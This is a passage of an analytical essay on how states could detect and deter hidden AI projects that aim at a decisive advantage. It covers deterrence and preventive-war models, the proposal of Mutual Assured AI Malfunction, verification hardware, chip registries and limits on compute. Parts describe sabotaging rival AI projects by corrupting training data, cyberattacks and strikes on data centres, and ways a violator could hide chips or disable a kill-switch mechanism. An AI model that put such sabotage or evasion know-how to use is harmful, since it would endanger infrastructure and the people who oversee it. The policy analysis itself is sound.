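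Now suppose the defender learns to recognise a snippet of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it after a quarter of attacks. The merely suspicious signal now follows only half of attacks, so a defender who sees only that signal has more reason to suspect a false alarm. The chance of a real attack is now 2p/(1 + p), which equals one half when p is one in three. The attacker strikes more often, even though the defender has strictly better information. The defender now retaliates after the suspicious signal only a third of the time, down from two-thirds, and finds the snippet too rarely to make up for this.

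In the model, the defender sees one signal and decides once, so evidence does not build up and waiting does no harm. The model therefore cannot show how long a government should investigate. But a deadline probably makes the same problem worse. If a violator knows that its rival will wait for one particular kind of proof, such as an intercepted order, it only has to keep that proof hidden until the deadline passes.

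Baliga and colleagues assume that attackers know roughly how good the defender's evidence is, but a secret improvement in forensics can only help the defender. They also find that a defender who can commit in advance to a retaliation policy faces fewer attacks from every attacker. The best policy promises more retaliation after some signals, but may promise less after very ambiguous ones. A government could apply this by announcing that it will act on strong circumstantial evidence of a hidden AI project, without promising to act on every rumour.

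In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because an uncertain defender will be tempted to use the mild weapon where it would otherwise have used the strong one. A milder response does less harm if the government is mistaken, so the government can act sooner. But a violator that expects only a mild response may decide to take the risk.

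### Why a short window leads to preventive action

When there is too little time for punishment, a government is under pressure to stop the project while it still can. Political scientists have studied this pressure in preventive wars, which states start because they expect to be weaker later.

Powell (2006) shows that such a war can occur even when both sides know everything about each other. In his model, two states divide a stream of benefits, and either can fight to lock in a share, though fighting destroys some of the benefits. A state that is about to become stronger would like to prevent an attack by promising its rival generous terms, but the rival does not believe the promise because the state can demand better terms once it is stronger. Powell's general condition for fighting is that the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds what the two states save by not fighting,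 which he calls the bargaining surplus.

In the simplest case, the rising state's chance of winning a war increases once, by Δ, and a war destroys a fraction d of the benefits. If both states are patient enough, the declining state fights when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

Suppose that war destroys 20 per cent of the benefits and the rising state's chance of winning is now 40 per cent. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60 per cent of what is left, which is 48 per cent of the original benefits. If the rising state's chance later rises to 60 per cent, it will demand 48 per cent of the benefits, leaving 52, so the declining state prefers peace. If the chance rises to 70 per cent, it will demand 56, leaving 44, so the declining state fights now.

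A decisive advantage is an extreme shift in power. If it raised a state's chance of winning from 50 per cent to nearly 100, its rival would prefer to fight unless fighting destroyed at least a third of the benefits. A nuclear war would destroy far more, but if sabotage destroyed only 2 per cent, even a shift of three percentage points would justify it. In Powell's model, though, fighting settles the matter for good, while a state that loses a data centre can build another.

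The solution would be for the stronger state to make a promise it could not later break. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the dangers of racing to build general AI, and think it especially plausible if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate its rivals. The state could build this promise into its AI by training it to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any successor that would help. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, raises this possibility but doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint.

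#### Hidden arming

The states in Powell's model can see the shift in power coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from decisions to invest in weapons, which a rival can threaten to punish. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and nobody fights. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may try to present its new strength as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

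A government may have reason to attack a rival even when its searches find nothing. As a rough calculation, suppose it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival has a hidden project, and that its searches would have found one 62 per cent of the time, as in the earlier two-year example. If the searches find nothing, the chance that a project exists falls only to 14 per cent. If stopping the project would do a tenth as much harm as its success, the government should still attack. Such reasoning can go wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over suspected weapons programmes, and investigators afterwards found no stockpiles.

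#### Waiting until success seems near

A government that can attack at any time has a reason to wait, because a rival's project may fail by itself. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state working on a nuclear weapon while another watches its progress imperfectly. Unless they reach a deal, the watching state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. The timing of the programme's advances and of their discovery depends on chance, so some programmes succeed by surprise and some attacks may be mistakes. In an appendix, Bas and Coe prove that no war occurs once the weapon exists, because the watcher then prefers to offer terms that the new nuclear state will accept.

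What counts as imminent depends on the stakes. Suppose an attack costs W, the project's success costs L, and each month there is a 5 per cent chance that the project collapses or the two sides reach a deal. Let h be the chance that the project succeeds in the coming month. Waiting one more month is worthwhile if

h(L − W) < 0.05(1 − h)W.

If the project's success would harm the watcher twice as much as attacking it would, the watcher should wait until h reaches about 4.8 per cent a month. If success would do ten times as much harm, the threshold is about 0.55 per cent. A government that fears a decisive advantage will therefore regard a project as imminent much earlier than one that fears a modest setback, and will attack more projects that would have failed.

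The prospect of an attack also affects negotiation. In a separate theory of nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach a deal early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. Immediate conflict, rather than only sanctions, enforces a late deal. But a late deal also has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and continue its programme. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, the 2016 model implies that improved intelligence, sabotage and the ability to attack may discourage some states from seeking weapons but encourage others.

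### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose basing deterrence on preventive action. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, any state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it nears completion. The name echoes Cold War mutual assured destruction, but the threatened response comes before the harm instead of after it.

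The proposed responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. A state could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could avoid these responses by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

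They describe this as both a policy to adopt and a situation great powers already face. To make it more stable, they recommend that states explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

#### What rivals have to see, and by when

The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. A rival has to find out that the recursion is happening, where the chips are, and whether the work is dangerous enough to justify an attack. It can disable a data centre without knowing who owns the site or ordered the work, but to send a warning, it has to identify someone to receive it.

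Suppose that a recursion takes 12 months to produce a decisive advantage. If a rival needs two months to confirm what it has noticed and another month for sabotage to take effect, it must notice the recursion by month 9. If the recursion takes six months, the rival must notice it by month 3. If the recursion takes three months or less, the rival has no time to notice it and the red line is useless.

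In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that responding only once research is automated means responding about as late as possible. That threshold is also blurry, because AI takes over research gradually, and a state can advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres.

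In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that there would be time to disrupt a recursion, since most projections say it would last months to years. If that proves too optimistic, the same inspections could support an earlier red line. They add that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that limit lies.

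The reply is reasonable if the recursion takes a year or two. If it takes six months, the reply depends on a rival noticing within three months that researchers in another country have handed their work over to AI. Even inside the laboratory, the line between heavy use of AI and full automation may not be clear. Vagueness may deter a cautious state, but it doesn't help the rival decide when to act.

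Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals will not see each other's AI progress well enough. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but new algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and it is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying creates a further problem, because the access a state needs to monitor a project also lets it steal the work.

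Arnold expects two kinds of error. One state might see another stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a real breakthrough until it is too late. A state that fears being attacked by mistake may also decide to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but attribute that risk to the race for superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They argue that frightened states would consider sabotage anyway, and that agreed inspections and a known ladder of responses would make those states' decisions less haphazard. This is a good argument for inspections, but it does not show that a state could tell a dangerous project from a harmless one in time.

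Abecassis also argues that the plan for getting those inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand access. But without access, a state may not know which project to threaten. It could threaten data centres in general, or assets unrelated to AI, but that would be much more provocative than disabling one dangerous project.

#### Whether sabotage stops a project or only delays it

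Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can usually return to an earlier one if someone corrupts the latest. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's centrifuges at Natanz, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In exercises where players represented the United States and China, each side commonly sabotaged the other, but both kept making progress.

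A delay can still be valuable. If the leader is four months ahead and sabotage delays it by three, its lead shrinks to one month and may never become decisive. But if sabotage delays it by six months, the follower moves two months ahead. The follower is then using sabotage to win the race, and the leader has a strong reason to retaliate.

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a state even if sabotage worked. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a state ends up in much the same position whether it halts its project or rivals destroy it, because it loses the project either way. As with Iklé's restorative measures, sabotage that may fail deters only if losing the project also wastes money or leads to further harm.

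Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even against a state that will not be deterred. The state must spend money protecting its data centres, which leaves less for research. If it accepts that expense and refuses every inspection, its rivals learn how determined it is and can justify stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect few states to race regardless of the consequences if they foresee this response.

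This part of the reply uses sabotage to stop a project rather than deter it, so its success depends on how much damage the sabotage does. It also creates a choice between secrecy and deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues value sabotage that leaves few signs, because training runs often go wrong on their own. For more than a year, Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts and incompetence for problems caused by Stuxnet. An attack mistaken for ordinary failure slows the project but gives its owner no warning to stop.

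#### Whether a state would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that mutual sabotage compares unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. AI development may be hidden from outsiders, and it has no line as obvious as a missile launch. Victims of an AI-run attack may be unable to tell who launched it, and their means of retaliation may not survive. Sabotage might also fail, and the target might treat it as an act of war. In 2018 the United States said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war by sabotaging American AI.

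Hendrycks and Khoja argue that survivable weapons and proof of who attacked are requirements for retaliation, and that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state disrupts a project because the project threatens it, not in response to an attack, so it doesn't need weapons that would survive one. They add that the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if that state could never prove who was responsible.

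Deterrence by denial does not require the target to identify its attacker, but after an act of sabotage the target still has to work out who was responsible. A government whose data centre has failed may take months to name the culprit, as American officials often have, or it may blame the wrong rival and retaliate. The delay makes the saboteur harder to punish, but it may leave an innocent third country at risk of retaliation.

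The RAND researchers also warn of attacks launched too early on poor intelligence, and call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for dominance as the coercive act and sabotage as self-defence. They respond to the worry about early attacks as they do to Arnold, by saying that the danger comes from the race itself. Wildeford and Delaney add that governments treat training an AI model as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand the stakes better. They compare it to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

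Delaney later broke the argument into three premises and put rough numbers on it, using the case of an American lead and a Chinese response.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

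Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that the dynamic works as described. They also imply about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, which may be the most dangerous outcome. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and raising or lowering all three by ten points would change the 25 per cent to 39 or 15 per cent, respectively.

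The speed of AI progress affects the first two premises in opposite ways. If AI advances too quickly, China may not notice in time. If it advances slowly, China may expect to catch up and see no reason to attack. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond, but near the lower end of that range, China would have little time to confirm its suspicions.

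### Detection still has to come early

Ordinary deterrence is weak when a violator's success could let it escape punishment. MAIM addresses this weakness by having states sabotage the violator's project before it succeeds. If the sabotage works, it doesn't matter what punishment would still have been possible afterwards. Sabotage can also be quicker than sanctions or a public accusation, and a state can carry it out on its private judgement.

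But faster action does little to help a state that has not noticed the project. In the earlier example of a hidden two-year project, identification and response took eight months, and searchers had a 62 per cent chance of finding the project in time. If prepared sabotage cut those eight months to three, searchers would have until month 21 instead of month 16, but their chance would rise only to 67 per cent. The gain is small because construction is over by those extra months, and the site gives off few new signs.

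For a one-year project in an existing building, the same change raises the chance of interference from 11 per cent to 24 per cent. More than three-quarters of such projects would still succeed or fail without interference, however willing the rival was to act on incomplete evidence.

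## Speeding up the response and slowing the violator

In the earlier examples of hidden projects, a response had a 62 per cent chance of coming in time against a two-year project that built its own site, but only an 11 per cent chance against a one-year project in an existing building. If the violator can't be punished once it has the advantage, the deterrence condition requires a punishment worth 0.6 times the prize for the first project and 7.7 times for the second. Both examples allow two months for identification and six for response. The two projects are useful baselines because a measure that works well against one may do little against the other.

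### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Giving inspectors more access is the obvious way to detect violations sooner, but states often refuse it. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*), and that year's treaty left out underground tests, for which inspectors were most needed.

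The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Access that lets a state confirm its rival is complying also reveals the rival's vulnerabilities, which the state could exploit in a later war. An agreement therefore needs enough access to deter cheating, but not more than each side will tolerate. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each side and each yearly inspection gives away secrets worth 2. Each side will accept up to five inspections. If four are enough to deter cheating, they can agree, but if it takes seven, they can't, even though both would gain from an agreement that both kept.

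The trade-off is worst where forbidden and permitted work happen in the same building. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, which looks like little else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it is full of unrelated commercial secrets. Daley places AI between these two cases. A large data centre is easy to see, but the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

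Better instruments can make agreement harder. If AI analysis cuts the number of inspections needed from four to three but doubles the value of the secrets each one reveals, each side will accept only two and the agreement fails. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict its data, the gaps leave doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring. He proposes designing the monitoring so that it reveals little beyond whether the state is complying, and so that the inspected state can check what the monitors collected. He admits that whether this would work against a hostile state is conjecture.

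In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful. They propose putting special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and using a separate data centre, which both sides have checked, to process sensitive records without revealing them. They judge that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. That may be too late, since some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research in 2027.

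Money is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and later costs at perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. They also report that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. But 1 per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count is about 200,000, enough for a large hidden project even if declared sites were monitored perfectly.

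Daley's proposal also works only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that expects this has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rivals.

### Narrowing the suspects in advance

Governments can do much of the work of identifying a violator before anyone breaks the rules. If investigators start with 20 equally likely suspects and gather evidence at the same steady rate as in the earlier two-suspect example, they need about 12 months to reach 95 per cent confidence. If a registry of chips and their owners has already ruled out all but two suspects, they need about six months.

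*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes an especially strict registry. It would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. It would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about 18 days and the upper one in about five years. A violator in a hurry would therefore have to combine many small clusters. Daley points out that spreading a run across firms or countries creates accounting and attribution problems.

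Tamper-evident logs help with that problem. In a common design, each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so changes to old entries can be detected. Investigators can then rely on records made months earlier. An owner can still leave a job out of the log, so Daley would have a joint secretariat compare the logs with chip inventories and other evidence. In the RubyGems case, outsiders took four months to trace the attack to OpenAI. If the company had kept complete logs and been required to check them on request, tracing the attack might have taken days.

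A registry can also point to the wrong culprit, because the registered owner of a chip may be the victim of a theft or a front for someone else. Treating a match as a reason to ask the owner for an explanation is safer than treating it as proof of guilt. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the American government has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline could resolve an accident or a theft as quickly as OpenAI and Hugging Face resolved their incident once they compared evidence, but a government hiding its own project would lie.

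### Preparing the response

A system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model provides "information, not a warning", as Daley puts it. He wants the parties to decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. He also wants a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that rise from closer inspection to suspended market access.

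The response times in this table are rough guesses, to compare with the six months in the baselines.

| Measure | Response time | Harm if the suspicion is wrong | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade penalty agreed in advance | 1 month | Lost trade until the accused clears its name | May not stop the project |
| Closer inspection | Days | Some secrets exposed | Only gathers evidence |
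| Freeze on chip deliveries | 2 weeks | Late deliveries | The project may already have its chips |
| Forfeited deposit | Days | Small if the holder can return it | Few would lodge a large enough one |
| Switching off declared chips | Hours or days | Lost computing time | Hidden chips keep running |
| Restarting a paused rival project | 1–2 months | The pause may collapse | May restart a dangerous race |

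Agreeing on a penalty in advance saves the months that governments otherwise spend choosing one and persuading allies. Those steps delayed European sanctions for years after WannaCry. But the penalty may still take a long time to hurt the violator.

Small, reversible steps make sense on weak evidence. Suppose a freeze on deliveries would do a hundredth as much harm as the project's success, and would have a one-in-ten chance of stopping a real project. The freeze is then worthwhile once there is a 10 per cent chance that the project is real. But a freeze also alerts the violator, and one that already has its chips may then hurry or improve its cover.

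A deposit makes a penalty more believable, because the holder already has the asset and only has to keep it. Iklé doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices needed to punish a cheat, but keeping a deposit requires fewer sacrifices. A regulator could ask an AI company for a bond before each large training run, so the money would still be available after the executives responsible had left. But a violator with a decisive advantage might force the holder to return the deposit. For the one-year project, even a deposit worth several times the prize might not be enough, and no government would put up that much.

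Under Plan A, each country's data centres act as something like a very large deposit. In the version Tom Davidson describes in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country to keep running. If one side breaks the agreement, the other stops the messages and destroys the data centres, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. Stopping the messages is a much better first step than destroying the data centres, because the sender can resume them if the suspicion proves wrong. However, a violator might have secretly disabled the mechanism.

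A paused rival can also prepare to restart its own project. In Gan's model, each month needed to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. Plan A lets countries keep some chips in "cold storage", where the other side can't attack them. These chips could speed up a restart, but a violator could also use its own, so inspectors would need to watch the stored chips. If the evidence is weak, the rival can begin by recalling staff and testing equipment, and resume training only once it strengthens.

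### Limiting compute or limiting algorithms

Limiting a violator's computing power lengthens the time it needs to gain a decisive advantage, but by how much is uncertain. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower. If that is right, halving a project's computing power would make the explosion about 1.7 times slower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which the length of task that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth of computing power. In that model, halving the growth rate of computing power would double the time needed to reach any greater task length. But the model rules out a software-only singularity, which is the case that matters most for a violator with a fixed stock of hidden chips.

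Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for large experiments one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. If that need is severe, a violator short of chips will make little progress, but limits on chips will delay the violator much less if AI researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

Limits on algorithms are harder to enforce, because a violator can steal an idea or find it in a published paper. Plan A therefore restrains new algorithms but lets legal computing power grow. One of the plan's designers explains in a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's research list that, unlike computing power, algorithms spread to covert projects.

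#### Davidson's objection

Davidson replies that the legal chips are themselves a danger. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He assumes each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. If the agreement broke down, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. A violator could also immediately use algorithms that companies had published but the agreement had banned.

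The next table applies the deterrence condition for two random times to a government that seizes its own declared data centres. It assumes a mean total delay of five days and no surviving punishment.

| Year of the breakdown | Mean time to advantage | Required punishment, as a multiple of the prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 1 year | 0.01 |
| 2033 | 15 days | 0.3 |
| 2040 | 14 hours | 8.6 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because some experiments take days however many chips a project has. If each tenfold increase in chips speeds up the explosion only 3.5 times, the low end of the AI Futures Project's range, the required punishment in 2040 is about twice the prize. That is still a very large punishment to have to threaten when investigators need only five days.

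*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes that the designers' answer includes mutually assured compute destruction. Davidson doubts that countries could detect a violation and destroy the data centres within days, but his main worry is that they would choose not to. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from attacking in a nuclear standoff would here stop it from enforcing the agreement, because the violator would destroy its data centres in return. The attack would also have to include chip factories and robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild, so carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because its computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth if both sides lost everything but the chips in cold storage.

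Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could eventually carry out the attack without human approval. That would save days of deliberation, but a mistaken attack would have terrible consequences. A 1 per cent monthly chance of a false alarm would mean a 70 per cent chance of at least one mistaken attack in ten years. To keep the ten-year chance below 1 per cent, the system would have to average less than one false alarm in about 12,000 months.

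#### Limiting compute first

Davidson leans towards limiting chips and chip factories first and allowing slow progress in software. He argues that countries could easily permit more chips later but would be very hard to persuade to destroy valuable ones. However, software progress may produce AI whose reasoning people cannot read, whereas larger models could reach the same ability with more readable reasoning. New algorithms would also leak to hidden projects, though developers could reduce this leakage by favouring methods that work only at large scale or on specialised hardware.

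The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of its plan that mainly limited computing power would address the objection and be "more enforceable". It lists this version as worth developing but does not adopt it. Scher and colleagues would restrict both computing power and research on algorithms, since limits on chips alone become less effective as algorithms improve.

Much of the disagreement depends on which violator one fears. Growth in legal computing power doesn't slow a hidden project, but it makes a lead harder to gain because the project must overtake a much stronger legal industry. The same growth is dangerous if a government takes over its own declared data centres. Inspectors should notice a takeover far sooner than a hidden project, but in 2040 even a few days could be too long. Limiting chips first therefore seems safer until governments have shown they can detect and stop a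 takeover within days. Limiting chips first would also require good security for algorithms, or hidden projects would benefit.

### A wait between generations

In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different way to slow development. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but called for laws that set "speed limits" on AI improving itself. The main limit is a wait before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. That 14-day wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

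Suppose an intelligence explosion takes 12 months and passes through four new models, with a wait after each. The legal wait would add 8 to 12 months, and Anthropic's own wait would add about two.

A secret violator would ignore the rule and could even benefit from it. A hidden project working at two-thirds of full speed would take 18 months, while a law-abiding company that would otherwise have finished in 12 would take 20 to 24.

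The wait helps indirectly. It keeps the best legal models weaker for longer, so anyone who steals one starts from a less advanced model. It also creates a clear rule to enforce inside declared companies. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside these companies with the same access as employees, and they could notice within days if a company used a new model for research too early. An American law could not impose the same rule on Chinese companies, so Amodei also wants coordination with China and continued controls on chip exports.

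### Which measures help most

Each row changes only one quantity from the baseline. The figures assume that a project uses its chips only for AI research, and that having fewer chips doesn't make a project harder to notice.

| Change | Two-year project: response in time | Required P/G | One-year project: response in time | Required P/G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 62% | 0.61 | 11% | 7.7 |
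| Identification cut from 2 months to 2 weeks | 64% | 0.57 | 15% | 5.5 |
| A fifth of the punishment survives the advantage | 62% | 0.54 | 11% | 3.0 |
| Response cut from 6 months to 1 | 67% | 0.48 | 24% | 3.2 |
| Violator's computing power halved | 71% | 0.41 | 32% | 2.1 |
| Monthly chance of detection doubled | 86% | 0.16 | 22% | 3.6 |
| Violator's computing power cut to a tenth | 94% | 0.06 | 86% | 0.17 |

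The tenfold cut in computing power ranks first for both projects. A smaller site would be harder to find, but even if that halved the monthly chance of detection, the response to the one-year project would still come in time in 62 per cent of cases. The cut is also the hardest measure to achieve, because it requires control of the chip supply and good tracking of chips already sold.

Among the more modest changes, doubling the chance of detection lowers the required punishment most for the project that has to build a site, because construction gives searchers plenty to find. For the project in an existing building, halving its computing power lowers the required punishment more than doubling the chance of detection does. A faster response is also slightly more effective than doubling the chance of detection for that project, and it exposes fewer secrets. Faster identification helps least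 for both projects, because the owner of a hidden project is usually obvious once someone finds it. It would matter more against an anonymous attacker or a violator with many plausible scapegoats.

Any one of the modest changes alone would deter the one-year project only if the punishment were at least twice the prize. If governments halved the project's computing power, doubled the chance of detection, and cut identification to two weeks and response to one month, the response would come in time in 69 per cent of cases, and a punishment a little under half the prize would be enough.
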